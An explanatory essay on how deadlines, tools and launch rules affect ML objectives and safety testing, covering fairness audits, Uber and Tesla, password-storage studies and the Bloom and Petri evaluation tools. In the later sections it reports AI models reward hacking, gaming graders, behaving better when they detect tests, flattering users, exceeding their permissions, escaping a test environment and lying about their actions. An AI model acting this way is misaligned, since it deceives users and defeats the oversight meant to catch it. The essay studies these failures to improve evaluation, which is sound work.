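When deciding which groups to check first, several teams wanted to start with those whose data they already had or whose problems they could fix quickly. One example was speakers of British English, for whom the team could easily improve the product. But as Madaio et al. point out, these speakers are unlikely to get especially poor service. The teams had shifted from asking who was worst off to asking whom they could help soonest, much like the shift at CarCorp.

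More time would not have solved all of these teams' problems. Privacy rules stopped some from collecting the demographic data they needed, so they considered asking colleagues for data instead. On the fraud-detection team's project, the client's business side and its fraud specialists came close to "a literal fight" over how strict the model should be. The team eventually gave in to the business side, and a longer schedule might not have changed that.

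*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest account of teams dropping a measurement for lack of time. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten companies and surveyed another 267. Many teams didn't know the race or gender of individual users. A few tried to check for unfairness with coarser data, such as the make-up of a region or organization, but all of these soon gave up, citing limited time and resources. One interviewee also called it "a fairly intimidating research problem", so a lack of expertise probably contributed.

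In the survey, only 21% said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". Teams that didn't prioritize fairness at all would probably not use extra time to work on it. The interviews may overrepresent people who cared about fairness, because Holstein and colleagues looked for teams whose products had already received bad press.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) makes the causal claim most directly, reporting that time pressure leads people to focus on short-term goals that are easier to measure. It lists this as one of seven difficulties, along with performance reviews that ignore responsible-AI work and engineering teams that lack the skills for qualitative research. The findings come from interviews with 26 people, from 19 organizations, who worked on responsible AI, but the paper doesn't say how many of them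 mentioned each difficulty.

These four studies are based on conversations with about 119 people, many of whose jobs involved slowing product teams down. They are well placed to see what gets dropped, but they may blame the schedule for decisions a product manager would defend on other grounds. The studies are also several years old. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, still finds a need for agreed definitions of fairness, suitable metrics and formal processes. A team with none of these would struggle to evaluate fairness even if it had months to do so.

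### When time pressure helps

Findings on ordinary software are more mixed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured results, seven found that pressure made work more efficient, two found that it helped up to a point, and two found that it made work less efficient. Nine papers found that quality fell under pressure. Three found that it rose, but in two of these the difference could easily have been due to chance.

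One experiment, in which 130 students looked for faults in a program, shows how both effects can occur together. Students with less time found fewer faults each, but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find about as many faults as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, or 71% more faults with the same effort, though someone has to sort out the duplicates. By the same logic, five colleagues who each spend an hour criticizing a proposed target might find more problems than one who spends a whole day on it.

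Time pressure harms some kinds of work more than others. In an experiment on writing database queries, people with less time didn't work faster and got fewer simple queries right. At one telecoms company, investigators traced 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms but only 17% for missing or wrong functions. A badly chosen objective could resemble either kind of defect. It can be like a faulty algorithm because working out what behaviour a reward encourages takes careful reasoning, as the participants who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty discovered. But a target that doesn't capture the intended construct is more like software that performs the wrong function, and time pressure seems to account for a smaller share of those defects.

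Kuutila and colleagues also found that testing suffers most from delays, because it is the last stage before release and earlier delays reduce the time left for it. Model evaluation is likely to suffer in the same way. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, time pressure was the most common obstacle, named by 75%.

Time pressure can even improve decisions if people have to explain them. In an experiment on choosing software to buy, participants searched for information best when they had limited time and had to write down their reasons. By contrast, the participant Guo and colleagues described justified a target only after seeing its score.

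Nearly all of this research concerns how well people pursue a goal someone else set. An experimenter who counts faults or incorrect queries would not notice that a program accurately predicts the wrong thing. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that deadlines reduce testing than that they change objectives.

### Shorter testing at AI companies

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into a single week. According to the article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

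A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough for them. The team had held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

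The team also had a fallback plan, which was for OpenAI to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result would not have delayed the launch. But it could only help with problems that the testers could find within a week.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had further cut the time for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told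 the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks.

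Automation could well explain part of the change. If a program can now do in an hour what took a person a week, a shorter test isn't necessarily weaker. But testers can only automate a search for things they already know to look for. If GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its capabilities, a faster version of the known tests might have missed them. A comparison of what the long and short tests found would help settle this, but neither the newspaper's sources nor OpenAI published one.

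Competition doesn't always determine when a model is released, as a more recent case shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a new model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches on 30 July. Both decisions came soon after public incidents, when the companies could expect blame for another one. A subtle harm that nobody would trace to a model might not have caused a delay.

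### Goblins

Engineers can also run out of time between one model and the next. OpenAI's April 2026 postmortem, *Where the goblins came from*, explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

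Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities that users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI had trained this personality with its own reward signal. To check whether that signal encouraged the creature words, the company compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers containing those words received higher rewards. The reward was a proxy for a playful, nerdy style, and it had come to favor mentions of goblins without anyone intending it.

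The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model produced more creature metaphors and some of its answers became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

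OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, which did not change what the model had learned.

OpenAI doesn't blame a deadline, and low priority explains at least the first few months of delay, since a few extra goblins seemed harmless. The case shows that a faulty reward can affect the next model if finding the fault takes longer than the gap between training runs. A team in that position can wait, restart an expensive run or patch the result. Patching made sense for goblins, but a reward that slightly favoured flattery or overconfidence could affect later models in the same way, and staff would find it much harder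 to spot.

### Uber's self-driving cars

A test drive for an important passenger is a poor test of safety, because some mistakes are far more likely than others to show up during the ride. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason once every 10 miles and faces a real emergency once every 100,000 miles. On a 20-mile ride, the passenger should expect needless braking twice, but has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing a real emergency. An engineer could make the ride much more pleasant by making the car slower to brake, and the passenger would almost certainly not see it brake too late in an emergency.

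On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

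The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The company added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It had also disabled the emergency braking system built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, while Uber's software was driving.

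Another setting let the car's braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Even without the one-second delay, 1.2 seconds of braking would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit on how fast braking could increase from 5 to 20. With that setting, 1.2 seconds of braking would reduce the car's speed by about 16 miles per hour.

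The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed, through poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

Five days after the crash, Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in the New York Times that Uber's team had been preparing to give its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a glitch-free ride in April. He drew on internal documents and people familiar with the programme. He wrote that the cars were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions, while Google's sister company Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in tests in California.

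In November 2018, Julie Bort of Business Insider reported more serious allegations from current and former employees. They said that managers wanted a smooth ride for Khosrowshahi, and that the product team had asked engineers in a document to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride. Bort also reported that, according to an email two days later, engineers were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Uber responded that its team was focused on returning to the road safely and would resume testing only after making key safety improvements.

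If this account is right, the demonstration changed the evaluation target from driving safely to driving smoothly, and engineers soon changed the software to match. The order of the two messages supports that reading but doesn't prove it. False alarms were also a safety problem, since a car that stops suddenly for no reason can get hit from behind. Engineers might have suppressed hard braking even if they weren't trying to impress an executive, assuming that an attentive operator would handle emergencies. The NTSB confirmed the settings and the worry about false alarms, but didn't mention a demonstration in its finding of probable cause.

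### Tesla's most visible drivers

In July 2024, Grace Kay reported in Business Insider that workers labelling video to train Tesla's driver-assistance software gave priority to clips from the cars of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and of well-known influencers who post videos of their drives. Her sources were current and former employees. Tesla, which has had no conventional press office since 2020, does not appear to have responded publicly.

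This practice would change the training objective without changing the loss function. Because training lowers the average loss, a driver who supplies more clips has more influence on the model. If 100 drivers out of a million supplied 5% of the clips, each would have over 500 times as much influence as an ordinary driver. The software would improve most on the roads that Musk and the influencers use, and people who watched their videos would overestimate how well it performs elsewhere.

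A more innocent explanation is that influencers provide unusually useful clips because they drive a lot, look for difficult situations and describe what went wrong. Many improvements based on them would also help other drivers. Kay's sources described how Tesla handled the data, but nobody has published a comparison of how the software performed for these drivers and for everyone else.

The evidence about an earlier Tesla demonstration is stronger because it comes from sworn testimony. In 2016, Tesla released a video in which a car appeared to drive itself. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, had testified in a lawsuit that the car followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had intervened during practice runs. He said the video was meant to show what the company could build, not what customers could buy at the time.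 That is a legitimate purpose for a demonstration, but success on one prepared route is very little evidence of safety on other roads.

### Did time change the objective?

If a deadline caused a team's choice of objective, the team would have chosen a different one with more time. The ideal evidence would be a team that faced the same decision twice under different deadlines, and none of these cases provides it.

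In the closest case, a small one, the language-model researchers found a better value of β, the weight that keeps a model close to its starting point, only after their main experiments. If they had tested β earlier, or had enough time and computing power to repeat the experiments, they might have changed this part of their training objective.

The abandoned audits in Holstein and colleagues' study are the next best evidence. The teams had started to measure fairness, so they knew of the better evaluation and wanted it. But "limited time and resources" could mean a deadline, a small budget or a manager who didn't care, and an interviewee may not know which of these mattered most.

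OpenAI and its critics agree that the schedule for GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 compressed the tests, so the deadline affected how the company evaluated the model. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed what it was testing for, or that longer tests would have led to a different decision. The staff who complained had expected the model to pass.

In the other cases, time was short and the objective was weak, but no evidence links the two. OpenAI chose the reward that produced the goblins long before GPT-5.5 started training. The source of the images also affected the COVID-19 models. At Uber and Tesla, the alleged cause was pressure to impress a particular person, and a later date would not have helped if that pressure had remained.

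Deadlines also can't be necessary for the effect, since Guo and colleagues' students drifted towards high-scoring targets with time to spare.

Two kinds of study could give a clearer answer. Researchers could repeat the students' task, randomly giving some people three minutes and others fifteen. They could also look at launches delayed for unrelated reasons, such as late hardware. If deadlines are the main obstacle, we would expect teams to use the extra weeks to run the checks they had dropped. If teams use the time to raise the same score instead, the schedule was probably not what kept them from running those checks.

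## Tools and defaults that make a better objective cheaper

When a deadline can't move, a good tool may still make the better objective quicker to use, which lowers d, the number of extra days in the toy rule. Hardly anyone has tested such tools for ML objectives against a control group, but security researchers have run tests of this kind with developers who store passwords. The choice is similar because storing passwords badly doesn't affect how a website works until someone steals the database.

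### What gets developers to store passwords safely

A careful developer stores a hash of a password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The developer also mixes in a random value, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, gave 40 students in Bonn up to eight hours to program the sign-up feature of a social network. They told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about the usability of programming tools. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made secure storage that the developer has to switch on. The others used JSF, which left them to build secure storage from basic parts. The table shows how many stored the passwords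 with some level of security.

| | Spring (ready-made, but off by default) | JSF (build it yourself) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to store passwords securely | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Told to store passwords securely | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without the instruction, the ready-made option made no difference, and only two of the 20 students tried to store passwords securely. Participants took about five hours on average, so they weren't short of time. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), an earlier report on the first 20 participants, found that none of those without the instruction thought the task needed a secure solution. The toy rule doesn't cover this case, because making an option easier can't help someone who hasn't thought of it.

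Among students told to store passwords securely, using Spring may have improved the quality of their solutions. Every secure Spring solution scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale, while the JSF solutions ranged from 2 to 6, but the groups were too small to be sure. All 12 students who succeeded had copied code from the web.

Some students said they would have been more careful for a real employer. To check, the researchers posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers, who used only JSF. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019), they report that 13 of 21 freelancers submitted a secure first version when the job description included a request for one, and 4 of 21 did when it didn't. They excluded one freelancer who suspected the job was a study. Paying €200 instead of €100 had no clear effect, though the sample may have been too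 small to detect a moderate one.

When a freelancer's first version stored passwords in plain text, the "start-up" asked for a fix. The median fix took just over three hours, in a job that took three days. One freelancer needed only four minutes and produced one of the best solutions in the study. So the safer option often took little extra time, and many freelancers said they had expected the client to ask for it.

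For her thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), Naiakshina added 36 company developers. They did better than the students, but the instruction and Spring still made a significant difference to their results.

### Safe defaults need good examples

Asking for security led many freelancers to try to protect the passwords, but often not in the right way. By the end, 29 of the 43 had hashed the passwords, but only 11 scored 6 out of 7, the highest score anyone reached. Another eight had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in a moment. One of them believed the result was "very tough to decrypt".

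Some of the best solutions were good because of a default. Twelve freelancers used bcrypt, which adds a salt automatically, or PBKDF2, which requires one as an input, and all 12 stored salted passwords. Only three of the 17 who used other hash functions added a salt. But freelancers chose their own function, so those who picked bcrypt may have known more.

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 256 Python developers to use one of five encryption libraries. Designers had tried to make three of the libraries easy to use, partly by leaving developers fewer choices to get wrong. On the simpler tasks, the odds that working code was also secure were 11 to 25 times as high with these three as with PyCrypto, the most popular library.

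But Keyczar, the library with the best security results, had poor documentation. Its users got only 23 of 91 tasks to work, and 18 of those solutions were secure. In a real project, many would probably have switched to another library. Good documentation and examples to copy helped people write working code more than a simple design did.

Another of the three, cryptography.io, has a layer of ready-made "recipes" and a low-level layer for everything else. Its users wrote secure code for the tasks the recipes covered but did much worse on the rest. Acar and colleagues also found that in about 20% of working solutions, developers thought their code was secure when it wasn't. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports the same mistaken confidence among developers writing code to store passwords.

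In *Let's Hash*, Geierhaas, Ortloff and colleagues (2022) built a website with correct, easy-to-use code to copy, and a second version that asks developers a few questions and then assembles the code. In a test with 179 freelancers, users of the site were 5 to 32 times as likely to write secure code as people who used their normal sources, depending on the task and the version. The site covers exactly the three tasks tested, so the results show how much a tool can help when it fits the job exactly.

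### What carries over to objectives

The easiest lesson for ML teams to apply is to ask engineers to justify the target. A project lead who writes "show how we know this target measures need" into the task may achieve more than an optional library feature. Scikit-learn's tool for tuning thresholds, like Spring's password storage, helps only people who look for it.

Library designers could also make the safer step automatic. Acar and colleagues cite a comparison of web applications built to the same specification, in which automatic protections improved security but developers often forgot the ones they had to add themselves. An ML library could report results for each group of people by default, or require users to specify how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm before it turns probabilities into decisions.

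A library could also warn someone who measures accuracy when only 1% of cases are positive. In an experiment with 53 GitHub users that Naiakshina and colleagues cite, 73% of those who received a security warning with advice improved their insecure code. A similar warning about metrics would be easy to test, but no one seems to have done it.

The comparison with security libraries doesn't extend to the choice of target. A library can include a standard way to store passwords because security experts largely agree on one, and it suits both a bank and a photo-sharing site. Nobody can write a default definition of healthcare need that suits every hospital, so a default can make a team consider its target but can't supply the right one.

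### Guides for choosing a target

Obermeyer and a colleague from the healthcare study later helped write the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), published by the University of Chicago's business school. Its first step is to define the problem by asking what information an ideal algorithm would provide. For the hospital software, that would have been how much care each patient needed, and the team could then have seen that the software was predicting something else.

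Chicago Booth offers the playbook to executives and regulators as well as technical teams, which makes sense because engineers rarely choose an objective alone. Writing down the ideal target may take an hour, but checking the actual target against it takes longer because the team needs a second measure, such as the number of chronic conditions, and has to compare groups.

The healthcare study shows that this approach can work when experts apply it to one system. No published trial seems to show whether teams that receive the playbook choose better targets than teams that don't. A guide is also easy to ignore. The students didn't turn on Spring's password storage, even though it was a better tool than a guide and easier to reach.

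### Toolkits and checklists

Fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are free libraries that compare a model's results across groups. An engineer supplies the predictions, the recorded outcomes and a column such as sex or race, and the library computes measures that would take much longer to program by hand.

In a 2022 study, Wesley Deng and colleagues had practitioners think aloud while they used fairness toolkits, and then ran a survey. Practitioners needed more help fitting the measures to their own product and explaining the results to colleagues. A toolkit saves programming time, but much of the work is deciding which differences between groups matter.

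Toolkits usually take the target column as given. A calibration check on the hospital software would have exposed the bias only if someone had replaced cost with a measure of illness. Many teams also lack the race or sex data that a toolkit needs.

Checklists can cover the earlier decisions. Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and published the work in 2020. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support individuals who already wanted to raise concerns, but warned that people may misuse one that doesn't fit how they work. They learned what practitioners wanted from a checklist but did not measure whether products improved.

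### Showing relevance beside the score

Guo and colleagues tested their software on the choice of target itself, and the students who saw a relevance score chose more relevant targets. The score is cheap to calculate. Once a language model has turned the descriptions of the goal and the target into lists of numbers, g and t, the software computes their cosine similarity:

relevance = (g · t) / (|g| × |t|)

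The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator adjusts for their lengths as vectors. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. No one has to collect data or train another model, so a team could score thousands of candidate targets in minutes.

The score depends only on the wording, however. "High healthcare needs" and "high healthcare costs" are similar phrases, so the software might well rate cost as a relevant target. Whether cost fairly measures need depends on who gets care, which a column's name doesn't show. The score is therefore more useful for catching an obviously irrelevant target, such as frequent hand-washing as a measure of mental health, than a plausible one with a hidden flaw. The researchers told participants to rely on their own judgement of relevance.

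Tools that only save time could lead engineers to choose worse objectives. Guo and colleagues describe an older system that trains a model on every possible target in a dataset and presents the results to the user. This saves a lot of work, but it steers people towards targets that are easy to predict.

### From a described behaviour to a score

For chatbots, the better evaluation target is often a behaviour that isn't recorded in any column of data, such as not flattering people. Researchers used to write test conversations by hand and build the software to run them, which could take weeks or months. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the software for running and scoring such tests. Two tools from Anthropic also generate the conversations. Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour at once, and Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

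Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, use the tool to measure "delusional sycophancy", which is when a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions. It works like this:

1. The researcher describes the behaviour in a few sentences, adds example conversations if there are any, and chooses settings such as the length of the conversations.
2. An AI model reads the description and works out in more detail what to look for.
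3. The model invents scenarios, for example a user who believes he can talk to his pet by telepathy.
4. For each scenario, a model plays the user and talks to the chatbot for up to five turns.
5. A "judge" model reads each conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the chatbot showed the behaviour.
6. The software reports the share of conversations that scored 7 or more. If 30 out of 100 did, the result is 30%.

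The researcher has the most to do before the full run. Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a small sample first, checking whether it captures what the researcher meant, and revising the description if it doesn't. The researcher checks the measure's validity at this step, which a hurried team could skip.

Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design, refine and generate tests for four behaviours. They ran 300 conversations per behaviour with each of 16 models. Most companies could probably afford the computing. If we assume, for illustration, that one conversation and its scoring use 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $10 per million, testing one model for one behaviour would cost $150. Long tasks for coding agents would cost more.

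Anthropic reports delusional sycophancy in 88% of conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% with Kimi K2 Thinking and none with its own Claude Opus 4.5. These results call for caution because an Anthropic model played the user and judged the conversations, but the low score for Kimi, a Chinese competitor, suggests that the judge didn't simply favour Claude.

### How far to trust the score

To test Bloom, its developers instructed Claude models to behave oddly in ten different ways and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

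They also scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means the same order, compared with only 0.23 for gpt-oss-120b, a free model from OpenAI. The developers had refined the instructions by looking at Claude's mistakes, so the comparison favours Claude. But a team that switched to a free model as the judge to save money might get a much worse measure without noticing.

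The choice of model to play the user also affects the scores. For one odd behaviour, growing more and more cheerful during a conversation, the average scores of the cheerful and ordinary versions differed by about 6 points when Opus 4.1 played the user, but by only 1 when GPT-5 did. A low score can therefore mean that the chatbot behaves well or that the model playing the user didn't provoke the odd behaviour.

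Gupta and colleagues don't recommend Bloom for checking whether code works or a proof is correct, because the judge may not be able to verify either. Bloom also simulates the users, so it can measure whether a chatbot encourages a delusion, but not whether a real person is better or worse off a month later.

### Who uses these tools in 2026

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also used Petri in a joint project with OpenAI. Among other things, researchers have used Bloom to look for models that write code only to pass particular tests.

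Running Petri takes more work than running one Bloom test, but it is still mostly automatic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 scenarios. Two models each play the user once in every scenario, which gives 362 conversations for every model tested. Three models from three companies then score each conversation, which gives 1,086 sets of scores. Using judges from several companies makes it less likely that one developer's preferences decide the result.

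In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Competitors may be more willing to trust a test that Anthropic doesn't control. The best-documented users are still AI developers, government institutes and safety researchers. It is harder to find out whether ordinary companies that build products on these models use the tools, though they could gain a lot from a test that takes days.

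### An available test can go unused

OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Bloom didn't exist yet, so adapting that test or writing a new one would have taken more work than it does now. But OpenAI had nearly two and a half years to do that work, and within days of the public complaints it promised better tests. That suggests the delay was less because a test was hard to build than because nobody required one. In the toy rule, the complaints raised s, the share of the harm that OpenAI had to answer for, while d stayed about the same.

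The students using Spring also had a solution available and no instruction to use it. But they hadn't thought of security, whereas some OpenAI staff were already discussing sycophancy. A reminder might have been enough for the students, but at OpenAI someone also needed the authority to require a sycophancy test before release.

### When the safety score becomes a box to tick

The main objection to these tools is that an easily obtained safety score is another convenient proxy. A team may run the test, get a good score and stop looking for problems that the test doesn't cover.

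The freelancers who used Base64 did something similar. The client had asked for secure passwords, and the request seemed to have been met because the text in the database no longer looked like a password. The researchers had deliberately posed as a client who knew nothing about security and would accept anything that looked hashed. A manager who only checks that a fairness or sycophancy score exists would be as easy to satisfy.

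Evidence from ML is more mixed. In a 2023 study whose title includes the phrase "a checkbox culture", Agathe Balayn and colleagues had 30 practitioners develop a model and describe how they dealt with possible harms. The researchers wrote that fairness toolkits had both good and bad effects on how people worked, depending on the person and the organization.

Many recent AI models can tell when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter that catches implausible messages before the model sees them. These changes cut by a median of 47% the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. They also hid some of the temptations so well that models overlooked them, so a few scores may have improved for the wrong reason. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on that runs tests with a product's real instructions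 and surrounding software.

Training a model on the score could make the problem worse. Bloom invents new scenarios each time, so a model can't pass by memorizing them, but it could still learn what the judge scores highly, as OpenAI's o3 seems to have done with its grader. Gupta and colleagues also warn that models may get better at recognizing these tests if the conversations end up in their training data. A team can reduce these risks by keeping the test out of training and using a different judge for the final check.

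The objection is weaker when the alternative is no test at all, because an easy-to-run test does harm mainly when it replaces something better. Even a rough sycophancy score would have given OpenAI's testers a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

An invented example shows how much a team can cut back before that happens. Suppose expert reviewers catch 50% of harmful updates, an automatic test catches 40%, and the two miss different updates independently. Together they catch

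1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%

If the team drops the review because it has the test, it catches only 40%, which is worse than before. If it keeps a shorter review that catches a share *r* of harmful updates, the combination is better than the old review alone when

1 − (1 − *r*) × 0.6 > 0.5

This gives *r* > 1/6, so even a review that catches 20% of harmful updates is enough. Independence is a generous assumption, because a subtle kind of flattery could fool both the reviewers and the judge. The team would then need to keep more of the review.

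Even a short review can catch a judge's common mistakes. If the judge overlooks flattery in 15% of the conversations, someone who reads 20 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one such mistake. At five minutes per conversation, the review takes less than two hours.

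## Launch rules and protected testing time

A two-hour review protects users only if someone has to act on what it finds. A failed launch-blocking check stops the release unless somebody waives it, whereas a release that fails a recorded check, like the groundedness score that nobody planned to act on, goes ahead unless somebody objects. A blocking check needs a pass mark that the team sets before it sees the result, and a named person who has to answer for any waiver. Having to answer for it raises that person's share of the harm, *s*, in the toy rule.

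Protected testing time changes a different part of the rule by lowering *d*, as a better tool does. If a company guarantees its testers ten days with the finished model, those days stop counting as delay, because nobody could have launched sooner.

### Who can waive a check

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies who decides on safeguards for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

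The leaders who can reject a recommendation also help set the launch date, so they may be weighing a safeguard against their own schedule. Someone needs the power to waive a check, because otherwise a faulty test could stop a good model. But "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a model had passed the check or been given a waiver.

### When a score and an expert disagree

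The framework covers catastrophic harm, so it doesn't apply to a flattering chatbot. OpenAI therefore made separate promises after it withdrew the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on rough proxies or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

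Blocking a launch because testers feel uneasy can make sense if their unease helps predict harm, even though it may sound unscientific. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 6 in 15, or 40%, chance of being harmful.

Now suppose the update does well in an A/B test. If 90% of good updates do well, but so do 80% of harmful ones because users enjoy flattery, the chance of harm only drops to

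(6 × 0.8) / (6 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.9) = 37%

If only 20% of harmful updates did well in the A/B test, the same result would lower the chance that the update is harmful to 13%. An A/B test with millions of ratings can be very precise and still provide almost no evidence about harm, so before overruling its testers, a team should ask whether a harmful model would have scored any worse.

If a launch has a 37% chance of being harmful, the threshold formula for false alarms and misses favours blocking it when a harmful launch is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless delay. At OpenAI's former pace of about five major updates a year, these testers would also delay a good update only about once every two years.

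### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI did add sycophancy tests, and it reported GPT-5's results in August 2025. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, has sections on hallucination, deceiving users about coding work, and mental-health conversations with simulated users. No heading in its chapters on health, hallucination and alignment mentions sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under another name.

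OpenAI also seems to add tests faster than it used to. In July 2026, some of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By early September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company had built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

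But system cards are poor evidence of whether a test can block a launch. OpenAI publishes them for models it has decided to release, so a model that failed a test and was never released wouldn't have one.

The best evidence is therefore OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the scope it was authorized to work in and the other about how it reported its actions to the user. OpenAI gave up a lot by holding the model back, because people expected it to work much better without human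 help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

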